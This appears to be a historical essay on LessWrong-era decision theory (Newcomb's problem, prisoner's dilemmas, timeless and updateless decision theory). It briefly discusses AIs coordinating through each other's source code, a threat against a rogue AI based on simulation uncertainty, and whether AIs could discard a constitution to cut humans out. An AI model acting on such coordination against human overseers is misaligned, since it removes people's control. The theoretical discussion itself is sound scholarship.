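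One commenter argued that if Omega predicts by simulating the player, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and in the simulation her choice causes the million to appear. Nelson's threat against a rogue AI relies on the same uncertainty. Others replied that the simulation was unnecessary, because the player should take one box even if the predictor were a human psychologist who was right 75 percent of the time. A sceptic then replaced the psychologist with a sociologist who predicts better than chance from a player's demographic background alone. He thought the player should take both boxes in that case, because the sociologist's prediction does not depend on how she thinks. His case is closer to the smoking lesion than to Newcomb's problem.

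A commenter who had written decision-making programs thought that the paradox came from philosophers' worries about the self. If two computers run identical software on identical inputs and each controls a robot arm, an engineer can treat the arms as if one computer moved both. If the programmer models Omega's prediction as a second arm driven by the same variable as the player's choice, a program that simply picks the action with the best consequences will take one box. This approach is close to Yudkowsky's Golden Law of 2003, and both still need someone to tell the program which parts of the world share its variable.

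### A prisoner's dilemma without sympathy

A few days after reading the post, one reader noticed that voting has a similar structure. Staying home saves a voter a little trouble whatever everyone else does, but if everyone who thinks alike stays home, their candidate loses. Yudkowsky's next important step also extended the argument from one player and a predictor to several players. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on 3 September 2008, he complained that the usual story of two criminals does not give readers a real prisoner's dilemma, because readers are not selfish enough.

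In his version of the standard game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose these are dollars, and a player values each dollar the other gets at w times one of her own. If the other cooperates, she gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other defects, she gets 5w by cooperating and 2 + 2w by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better if w is above two-thirds. A player who cares that much about the other faces no dilemma, so we can't infer from her cooperation whether she accepts the argument for defecting.

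Yudkowsky wanted a case in which w is zero and nobody feels bad about it. In his example, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. Each side gets one chance to take more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

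| | Paperclip maximiser cooperates | Paperclip maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Nearly everyone would choose to save three billion people instead of two, even if it denied an unfeeling machine two paperclips. Defection dominates, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and if both sides follow that reasoning, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky suggested that a Friendly AI could take humanity's place and an unfriendly one could be the opponent, so the story also describes a meeting between two machines with incompatible goals.

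Hanson objected that economists already knew this. Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including sympathy, and most textbooks say so, even if students tend to misunderstand. Yudkowsky replied that telling students to treat dollars as if they were final values works about as well as telling jurors to ignore hindsight. Both have a point. The post adds nothing to the mathematics of the game, but a reader can no longer agree with Hofstadter just because cooperation is decent, and has to say whether it is also rational.

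The post ended with that question and gave no answer. A commenter took Yudkowsky to be recommending defection and agreed with him. Yudkowsky replied, "I didn't say I would defect." He did not explain, and his story gives little reason to cooperate. Two copies of one program can expect to make the same choice, but humanity knows nothing about how the paperclip maximiser makes decisions. One reader said he would choose at random, because he saw only an endless regress in trying to guess its thoughts about his own thoughts.

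The next day's sequel, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had the two sides play 100 rounds. Repetition normally gives both sides a reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other in later rounds. But nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both sides defect there whatever has happened before. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One commenter thought that defecting in every round was obviously wrong, but he could not find the error in the argument. Another begged humanity to defect at least in the last round, since cooperating then would kill a million people for no benefit.

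### The slogan gets away from its author

By the spring of 2009, "rationalists should win" had become a motto on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky thought people were misunderstanding it. Some readers had taken him to mean that anyone who called himself a rationalist would overcome every obstacle. In *Rationality is systematized winning*, posted on 3 April, he said he might have to stop using the phrase. It came from Newcomb's problem, and he had aimed it at people who keep losing and console themselves with how reasonable they have been. He argued that if supposedly irrational people systematically and predictably do better than you, you should reconsider what you think is rational.

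Commenters pointed out that good decisions can turn out badly. A rational agent acts on what it knows, so it can maximise only its expected results. Yudkowsky answered that expected results are not the goal, because otherwise an agent could succeed by persuading itself that its lottery ticket would win. He also worried that people defend failed plans by saying how good they had looked in advance. Another reader suggested a more modest version, that rationalists should not *systematically* lose, and thought that this was all the Newcomb argument supported. That seems right. It allows for bad luck, and Yudkowsky's own title includes the same qualification.

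The modest version of the claim didn't catch on. LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality is systematized winning* recorded as a principle that rationalists should win, because there are actual criteria of success. In May 2012, *Rationality and Winning* corrected someone who had read most of Yudkowsky's essays and concluded that success in life is an important measure of rationality. A later post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, calls the short form of the phrase "a bit of a trap". In December 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he should have used more technical language from the start. He had meant that a person's results set an upper limit on how rational she can claim to have been.

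### Bayesians and barbarians

On 14 April 2009, eleven days after trying to rein in the slogan, Yudkowsky applied it to war. In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, a country of rationalists is invaded by barbarians who believe that dying in battle will send them to heaven. On a common view of rationality, the rationalists are doomed because each would rather have someone else do the fighting, and each civilian keeps back a sausage because no single sausage will lose the war. Yudkowsky said that if rationalists were bound to lose wars, he could not in good conscience tell people to become rational.

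He derived his answer from one-boxing. If a candidate wins by 100,000 votes to 99,998, any one supporter could have stayed at home without changing the result, yet he denied that all of them had wasted their time. For the same reason, he wrote, two AIs that used his kind of decision theory and knew each other's source code would cooperate in the true prisoner's dilemma, even if different makers had given them entirely different goals. He had withheld this answer in September, and it depends on conditions that the paperclip story does not include.

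He went further and claimed that a society of such agents would end up at Pareto optima instead of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A Pareto optimum is one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only outcome that is not a Pareto optimum. The Pareto optima therefore include the two outcomes in which one side exploits the other. So even agents who are certain to reach some Pareto optimum still have to bargain over which one where their interests differ.

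Yudkowsky proposed choosing the army by lottery. Suppose a community of 1,000 needs 100 soldiers, half of whom will die, and the barbarians will kill 30 percent of everyone if it surrenders. Before the draw, each member has a 95 percent chance of surviving if the community fights and a 70 percent chance if it surrenders, so everyone votes for the lottery. After the draw, a soldier has a 50 percent chance if he holds the line and a much better one if he alone runs away. Self-modifying AIs would solve this by changing their code before the draw, so that whichever of them were chosen would march to their deaths if necessary. Yudkowsky added that agents with a reflectively consistent decision theory would do the same without rewriting their code. Hofstadter had likewise asked the players who rolled dice for his billion dollars to abide by the result.

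Human soldiers cannot read each other's code, and Yudkowsky admitted that they do not meet the conditions of his theory. But people care about one another and about their reputations, and he thought that enough children who had never heard that rational people defect would volunteer. If too few did, the citizens could agree before the lottery to give the chosen soldiers drugs for courage and to shoot any who ran. Each citizen would vote for this because it improved his own chances, and for the same reason they would agree to obey a captain unless someone found a better way of acting together. Yudkowsky said that he was not defending the drafts of his own time, and that Americans who fled to Canada to avoid Vietnam had been right.

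A causal decision theorist could vote for every one of those measures. If deserters face a firing squad, running away no longer dominates, and a soldier can see this without having a view on Newcomb's problem. One-boxing explains why a human soldier might hold the line without the threat, but the plan for human armies does not depend on it. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this when a reader described his proposal as a two-tier form of rationality. He replied that dying at one's post after losing a fair lottery was not meant to be second-tier, but that people who could not live up to it might need enforcement. He said he insisted on the stricter standard because he intended to work with self-modifying AIs and had no interest in a theory that such an AI would want to rewrite. This ruled out both CDT and EDT in their usual forms.

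One commenter on the post agreed that perfect rationalists would beat the barbarians, but suspected that a society would be vulnerable while it was rational enough to doubt its orders and not yet rational enough to coordinate without them. He expected a country with the values and rationality of present-day Harvard to lose to one with those of thirteenth-century Mongolia, other things being equal. Another reader thought this was possible but far from obvious, because more rational societies have better science and richer economies, and democracies can safely arm their workers. Neither could measure how rational a society would have to be to overcome this weakness. They also couldn't check Yudkowsky's claims about ideal agents, because fifteen months after announcing his decision theory, he was still telling readers that he didn't have room to explain it.

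## 2009 and 2010: timeless decision theory

On 20 July 2009, Yudkowsky posted a list of problems on LessWrong that his decision theory could not solve, though he had not yet published the theory. He posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, on 19 August, and the Singularity Institute published a paper of more than a hundred pages on the theory in 2010. Timeless decision theory (TDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation appears. The theory is close to Yudkowsky's Golden Law of 2003, but he now had a way to work out the consequences, based on a mathematical treatment of cause and effect.

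### Seeing and doing

The treatment of causes came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents them with graphs in which each variable is a node and each direct influence is an arrow. In an example from the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, the season affects both the rain and whether a sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. To find the probability of a set of facts, one multiplies together the probability of each fact given its direct causes. Suppose that a quarter of days are in summer, it stays dry on 80 percent of those, and the sprinkler runs on 30 percent of them. If a sprinkler on a dry day makes the pavement wet 99 percent of the time, and a wet pavement is slippery 80 percent of the time, the probability of all five facts is about 4.8 percent.

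The graph also distinguishes seeing from doing. Someone who sees a wet pavement should think it more likely to have rained, but someone who has just poured water on the pavement should not. To calculate the effect of setting a node, Pearl deletes the arrows leading into it, gives it the chosen value and recalculates only the nodes downstream.

EDT and CDT use the same graph differently. EDT treats the agent's act as something she has observed, so the act can be bad news about its own causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind affects both the prediction and the act. CDT sets the node for the act, which cuts the arrow from her state of mind to the act and leaves no connection between her choice and what is in the box.

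Yudkowsky thought this cut gave a false picture of the world. He imagined Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and correctly expects the next one-boxer to find a million dollars. On his own turn, Bob drops the graph that correctly predicted everyone else's results and uses one in which his act has no causes. Suppose the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. A third button takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, paying $500 if it is. If Bob thinks his act has no bearing on the contents, he will press the button and lose the $100 as well. He can avoid this only by predicting his own choice before he makes it. A causal decision theorist can accept that Bob should predict himself better and still hold that his choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

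### A node for the answer

Yudkowsky's own contribution starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both and know their complete starting states, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50 percent. By the usual rules for causal graphs, knowing the starting states makes the two displays independent, so the chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second should be 25 percent. But nobody sensible would pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens.

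You know everything about the machines but not the answer to 678 × 987. This is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from things you already know. Yudkowsky represented it by adding a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display. The node describes your ignorance, not a physical cause. Given that ignorance, the two displays are related as if they had a common cause.

He then treated decisions the same way. In his example, Andy is a mind running on a computer. The predictor copies him soon after 7 a.m., gives the copy the same choice, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Neither choice causes the other, but Andy and the copy carry out the same computation, so the graph has a single node for its output, with arrows to both choices. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the opaque box. CDT sets the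 node for what Andy physically does at 8 a.m., while TDT sets the node for the output of the computation.

*Ingredients* gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly tidier notation is:

argmax_A Σ_O U(O) × P(C yields A □→ O | R)

- A is an action open to the agent, and argmax_A picks the action for which the sum is largest.
- O runs over the possible outcomes, and U(O) measures how good each one is.
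- C is the computation that the agent is carrying out now, which is the evaluation of this formula.
- R is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe.
- The symbol □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so". P gives the probability of this, which the agent calculates by setting the node for C's output to A.

The formula refers to itself, because C is the computation that evaluates it, but this does not lead to an endless loop. Kurt Gödel had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself, and Yudkowsky proposed using the same device so that the agent could suppose an output for C without first running C.

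### The formula at work

On the problems that Yudkowsky used most often, the three theories give this advice:

| | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

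In Newcomb's problem, Andy would get $1,000,000 if his computation yielded one-boxing, because the copy would take one box too, and $1,000 if it yielded two-boxing. The predictor does not need an exact copy. It could find the result of Andy's computation without going through every step, as the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. It could also simulate Andy in a blue room to predict what he will do in a green one, as long as his choice doesn't depend on the color of the walls. For a predictor that is sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attached a probability to it. The expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, so TDT still takes one box. Yudkowsky admitted that this treatment was somewhat ad hoc.

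In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow leads from the output of Susan's computation to her genes, so TDT recommends smoking for the same reason CDT does. This gives one-boxers an answer to Nozick's question about how the cigarettes differ from the boxes. The output of the agent's computation helps determine the prediction but does not affect the lesion.

Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum in his version, because smoking really does cause cancer. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum lowers the risk for everyone. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of abstainers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. He asked how the correlation between chewing and the gene could last once people had read the research. If they all followed CDT, they would all chew gum, and chewing would no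 longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore supposed that the gene changes how its carriers make decisions. If the decision procedure they share told them to abstain, every carrier would abstain. Abstaining would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and the carriers would lose the protection of the gum.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy works like Newcomb's problem. With the payoffs of the True Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 3 if her computation yields cooperation, because the copy cooperates too, and 2 if it yields defection. A follower of CDT defects, as she would against a psychological twin. One reader of the July post objected that if players may reason from symmetry, nobody needs TDT to solve the problem. Someone replied that an agent needs a theory that permits this reasoning, and that TDT permits it while CDT does not. The reply seems right, because a causal decision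 theorist can know that her copy will do what she does, but she cannot use that fact under CDT.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The July post opens with a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. He is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. You are both perfectly selfish, so he will take you to town only if he gains from it. He asks whether you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you arrive, and he will know if you are lying.

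Suppose you follow CDT. If you reached the town, you wouldn't pay, because paying would cost you $100 and gain you nothing once you had been rescued. You can predict this in the desert, so if you tell Ekman you will pay, he sees that you are lying and drives away.

EDT does no better, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. By the time you reach the cash machine, you know that Ekman rescued you. The probability that he did is 1 whether or not you pay, so paying is no longer evidence of anything good, and it costs $100. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, you have already seen the result of the prediction. An EDT agent who could look into the opaque box before choosing would take both boxes for the same reason.

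The loss is large if your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and Ekman is right 99 percent of the time. Someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,900, or $989,901, while someone who would refuse can expect $10,000. Being someone who would pay is better as long as Ekman is right more than about 50.003 percent of the time.

TDT treats your action at the cash machine and Ekman's prediction as outputs of the same computation. If that computation yielded "refuse", he would have read it in your face and left you in the desert. So you compare being alive and $100 poorer with being dead, and you pay. This works only if you count your arrival in town among the results of your output. If you take your arrival as settled before you start deliberating, you will refuse, as a follower of EDT would. *Ingredients* lists the Hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves but omits the worked examples, so it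 does not state this condition.

A follower of CDT in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to pay. *Ingredients* describes such precommitments as an expensive second best to following a theory that recommends paying without a contract, and treats the need for them as a sign that a theory is not reflectively consistent.

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky gave another reason to distrust CDT: its followers may pay to stay ignorant. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the predictor waits for your choice before filling the opaque box. CDT then recommends one-boxing, because a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000,000 to appear is worth far more than $1,000. Before the predictor does anything, a friend offers to tell you whether it will wait. If you listen, there is a 90 percent chance of hearing that it won't, in which case you will take both boxes and get $1,000. Listening therefore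 lowers your expected payoff from $1,000,000 to $100,900, so you should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to keep your friend quiet. Information can also hurt a player in ordinary game theory, where it changes what other players expect, so a causal decision theorist might blame the predictor here too, but it is still odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend avoiding information.

### The problems he could not solve

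In Newcomb's problem, the Hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the other party's action depends only on the agent's choice. Yudkowsky wrote that TDT worked only in such cases, and he listed several others that he could not handle. One was counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. TDT fails this problem because the coin does not depend on the agent's output.

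Another problem comes up when two agents try to predict each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, you want to cooperate only with a player who will cooperate if and only if he predicts that you will. He reasons the same way, so your choice depends on how his choice depends on yours, and so on without end. If your positions are symmetrical, each of you can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and the regress stops. Yudkowsky had no general way to stop it for many agents in different positions. In April he had claimed that two AIs with different goals would cooperate if they knew each other's code, but in July he could support this only where their reasoning was symmetrical.

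Robin Hanson had given Yudkowsky a third problem at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Then two of the six offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who have nothing, and those six can take a sixth each. Whatever the agents agree on, some other majority can do better. Hanson drew the hopeful conclusion that in a society of humans and AIs, the AIs could never settle on a new constitution that cut the humans out, because another deal would always undercut it, so the old constitution would survive. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that. He wanted a theory that showed what such agents would do, and he expected it to prove that they would discard the constitution.

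Readers pointed out that economists had studied the pie problem for years. In cooperative game theory, a game like this has an "empty core", meaning that every division leaves some group able to do better on its own. One reader added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution. Others tried adding a cost for delay or letting the players take turns making offers, which can produce a stable division but changes the problem.

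After the August summary, a reader found a game in which TDT loses to CDT. Omega has two AIs that run TDT and cannot change their code, and it invites you to submit a third. It shows your AI's code to the other two, then has AIs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing.

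Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to play against the other TDT program or yours. If it cooperates, the other TDT program will too, so it expects (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5. A TDT agent that had to play the game itself would rewrite itself to stop following TDT, so TDT is not reflectively stable here.

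Yudkowsky answered that the example lay outside the class of problems for which he had claimed stability, because Omega's AIs respond to how your program decides as well as to what it does. He also wondered whether the AIs might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. That would raise the question of who gets to make the first threat, which he couldn't answer. His defence is fair, but it leaves TDT in a position like CDT's, since CDT also does well in the problems that suit it.

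### If a computation had a different output

To use the formula, an agent must ask what would happen if its computation had a certain output. It is easy to ask what would happen if a wet pavement were dry, because it could have been, but a computation with fixed inputs has only one possible output. If Andy's computation yields one-boxing, then the statement that it yields two-boxing is as false as 678 × 987 = 669,168. Supposing that it yields two-boxing therefore leads to a contradiction. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so Andy cannot use logic alone to work out what would be in the box if he took both.

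In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky called this the singularity at the heart of decision theory. His answer was that Andy does not yet know which outputs are impossible. A causal decision theorist imagines a world in which Andy and his copy choose differently, and she can see that this is inconsistent. Andy, who follows TDT, imagines only worlds that are consistent as far as he knows. This explains how he can reasonably consider outputs he will not produce, but not how he should fill in the rest of such a world. For example, it does not settle whether, if 678 × 987 were 669,168, which is 18 less than its true value, 679 × 987 would still be 670,173 or would also be 18 less.

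The answer is obvious for exact copies, because the same computation has the same output everywhere. It is much less obvious for a computation that merely resembles the agent's, or that reasons about the agent without simulating her, and *Ingredients* acknowledges gaps in both cases. Yudkowsky replied that CDT was worse off, since its defenders took all their counterfactuals as given. He estimated that TDT, with the graph set up correctly, would solve 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. Setting up the graph is easy in a philosopher's puzzle, because the puzzle specifies what depends on what, but an AI would have to work out the graph for itself. The longer paper did not supply a method for doing this, and functional decision theory (FDT), the later version of the theory, still lacked one.

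Gary Drescher showed in February 2010 that the gap could lead to wrong answers. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another, and Yudkowsky had answered, in essence, that D depends on C if supposing an output for C lets us infer something new about the output of D. Drescher tested this on a game with transparent boxes. The predictor works out whether the agent will take only the large box if she sees $1,000,000 in it. It also picks a digit of pi too far along for her to calculate, and checks whether that digit is zero. It puts the money in the large box if either she will take only that box when she sees the money there or the digit is zero, but not both.

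The digit has a 10 percent chance of being zero, so an agent who would take one box finds the million 90 percent of the time, while an agent who would take both finds it only 10 percent of the time. It is therefore better to be a one-boxer. But suppose an agent using TDT sees the million. If she takes one box, she can infer that the digit is not zero, and if she takes both, she can infer that it is. Because the digit passes Yudkowsky's test, she treats it as depending on her choice. On that assumption the million is there whatever she does, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

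Her choice cannot affect the digits of pi and is only evidence about the digit, just as smoking is only evidence about Susan's genes. Yudkowsky had added the computation node to avoid treating evidence as influence, but his test for dependence allowed the same mistake. To rule it out, he needed an account of which mathematical facts would change with the agent's output and which would not.

### Readers become collaborators

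In the July post, Yudkowsky answered a question from someone on the Singularity Institute's summer project, who had asked whether any problem in Friendly AI could be separated from the rest and handed to other people. He wrote that the answer was almost always no, and that decision theory was the one exception he could think of. His remark suggests a practical reason, besides its urgency, why decision theory came so early in the institute's research. A reader could work on Omega's games with a pencil and a few books, and Yudkowsky thought one anthology on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma was enough to start with.

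Wei Dai told Yudkowsky that if he wanted help with timeless decision theory, he needed to publish the results he already had. Dai suggested writing for professional decision theorists, or for people who had read Joyce's book, so that the explanation could be shorter. Another reader agreed and offered to write an introduction to the background material.

Readers started work anyway. They knew from the list what a good theory should do, and could test their own ideas against it without having seen his. One reader said he had already avoided the regress in the prisoner's dilemma with a program that contains a description of its own code. Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August, six days before Yudkowsky's summary appeared. In the summary, Yudkowsky credited Dai and another reader, Vladimir Nesov, with possibly having solved one of the open problems.

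*Ingredients* opens with a second complaint from Dai, who asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since saying so would have saved people a lot of time guessing. Yudkowsky replied with the summary, nineteen months after he first told readers of Overcoming Bias that he had a theory. He described it as a list of ingredients from which someone with the right background could recreate TDT, and he was still not sure whether writing the full account would be the best use of his time.

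## 2009 and 2010: counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong on 19 March 2009. It describes one of the problems that TDT could not solve. Omega says that it has tossed a fair coin and, because the coin landed tails, asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest and predicts accurately, and you will never meet it again.

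Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Someone who refuses can expect nothing if Omega predicts perfectly. If Omega is right with probability p, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 dollars on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

If you knew about the game in advance, you could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also supposed that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel quantum worlds, so you can't console yourself that a copy of you in another world is collecting the $10,000. He then asked whether handing over the $100 would be an example of winning.

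Whether to pay was an awkward question for a community whose motto was "rationalists should win", because once Omega's coin has landed tails, the person who refuses is $100 richer than the person who pays. According to LessWrong's reference page on the problem, Nesov pointed out that one could take the motto as advice not to pay.

### After the coin has landed

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying has no good effects. An EDT agent refuses because it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is not evidence of anything good. Both agents assign heads a probability of zero when they decide, so they are choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

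The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as undefined. TDT links the agent's output to Omega's prediction, but the prediction matters only if the coin lands heads, and the agent already knows it landed tails. The coin would have landed tails whatever she decided, whereas in Parfit's Hitchhiker an agent who would refuse to pay never reaches the town. The wiki also mentions an argument by Yudkowsky for paying if Omega plays repeatedly. But CDT would also recommend paying in that case, because it would bring gains in later rounds, and Nesov's version has no later rounds.

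One reader of Nesov's post defended paying by changing the story. Suppose Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it had simulated asking you for $100 and you had refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The reader said that to be that sort of person, you have to pay when asked. Someone objected that Nesov's case was different, because the coin had already put him on the losing side and paying could not improve his chances.

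Another reader offered a more ordinary case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Most people who answered thought you owed Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you might pay him just because he is your neighbor and you may want him to do the same again. The case also lacks the condition that makes Nesov's problem difficult, which is that Bob would have given you the winnings only if he expected you to cover his losses.

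Nesov was not the first to think of such a game. A later comment credits a version to someone named Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007.

### Choosing an output for every world

Dai opened *Towards a New Decision Theory* by saying that he would try to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own, since there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon. The result became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT picks the response to each possible input that is best by its prior (the probabilities it started with), without first updating those probabilities on what it has observed.

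He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The AI has its own source code, S, and a string, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output, Y, which is its decision. The problem is what S should be.

Returning Y has consequences in mathematics as well as in the physical world. Any program that runs S on input X will get Y back and continue from there. The choice of Y also affects any program with a subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. Dai called these effects logical consequences. They play much the same role as the extra node in TDT's causal graph, but his theory doesn't need a graph.

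He then treated the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and preferences about how each of them should run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the rule formally. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y that maximises

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

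- E is one possible way for all the programs on the list to run.
- U(E) measures how much the agent would like them to run that way.
- M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent returned Y on input X. Dai called the part of the agent that supplies this number its mathematical intuition.

Under this formula, the agent does not eliminate the worlds that X rules out or raise the probabilities of the rest. It can ignore any program that does not depend on what S would return on input X, because that program contributes the same amount whatever Y is. A program that would never show the agent X still counts if it depends on what S would have returned for X.

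Counterfactual mugging contains a program of that kind. Dai started the AI with $100 and treated the two sides of the coin as two runs of a program, each weighted one half. (He had Omega ask for money on heads, but the table uses Nesov's version, in which Omega asks on tails.) On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on "tails" and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay.

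| Output of S on "tails" | Final balance on tails | Final balance on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, as it was before the toss, because the table compares what would happen in both runs for each output S could give on the input "tails". S knows that it is in the tails run, in the sense that it has received that input, but this doesn't change the comparison.

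Newcomb's problem can be written as a single program that runs Omega's prediction of S, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, then runs S and pays out. A perfect prediction always matches what S returns, so the payoff is $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both". If the predictor is sometimes wrong, the mathematical intuition gives the probability that the prediction matches, and the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT.

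So far UDT agrees with TDT and EDT, but it differs from EDT if the agent can see into the boxes. Suppose Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, will take that box alone. An EDT agent who saw the money would take both boxes. A UDT agent considers what S should return on the input "the box is full". If S returned "both", Omega would have left the box empty, so S returns "one box" and the agent leaves behind the $1,000 it can see.

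UDT also avoids a mistake that Gary Drescher found in TDT, where an agent treats a distant digit of pi as if it depended on her choice. A UDT agent does not condition on having seen the million, so she assigns the digit the same probability of being zero whichever output she considers, and she takes one box.

All of this relies on the mathematical intuition, and Dai could not explain how it works. He said that handling uncertainty about mathematics and translating human preferences into preferences about programs were both open problems. The table above is easy to fill in because a person can see that Omega's prediction depends on S. An AI would have to discover that for itself, just as a TDT agent would have to work out its own causal graph.

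In the discussion under the post, Dai wrote that he had had the essential idea in 2001 but had not taken it far, partly because he was less interested in AI then and partly because he assumed an AI should be able to come up with such ideas by itself. Yudkowsky gave a new reason for having kept quiet about the central part of TDT. He had been using Newcomb-like problems to test people who wanted to do AI research, by asking whether they could find a theory suitable for a self-modifying AI. As a recruiting test, this would mostly have found people who already liked such puzzles.

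### Choosing the whole policy

In February 2010, Dai found a simple problem that his theory could get wrong. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and you are copy 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

S has to work out what its output on input 1 implies about its output on input 2. Suppose choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so S expects to win nothing either way. Now suppose choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then seem worth $10, so S might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

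Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It lists every complete mapping from inputs to outputs and works out how good each would be. Here there are four:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first of the two on the list. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing a mapping, and then takes the action the mapping assigns to that number. In McAllister's notation, the agent picks the mapping f that maximises Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E) and then returns f(X). Since the input X does not appear in the sum, the agent could choose f in advance and look up its answers from then on.

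One reader pointed out that the first version could also solve the problem if its mathematical intuition led copy 1 to expect copy 2 to choose B, and led copy 2 to expect copy 1 to choose A. Another called this cheating, because it built the answer into the agent. The objection seems fair, since nothing in the situation makes one arrangement more natural than the other. An agent therefore needs a way to choose one, and UDT1.1 has it.

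Other readers thought the problem was too easy to need a new theory and explained how they would choose. Dai complained that they were missing the point. He wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one it might face. Someone building an AI needs such an algorithm and can't substitute a person's knack for finding the right answer each time.

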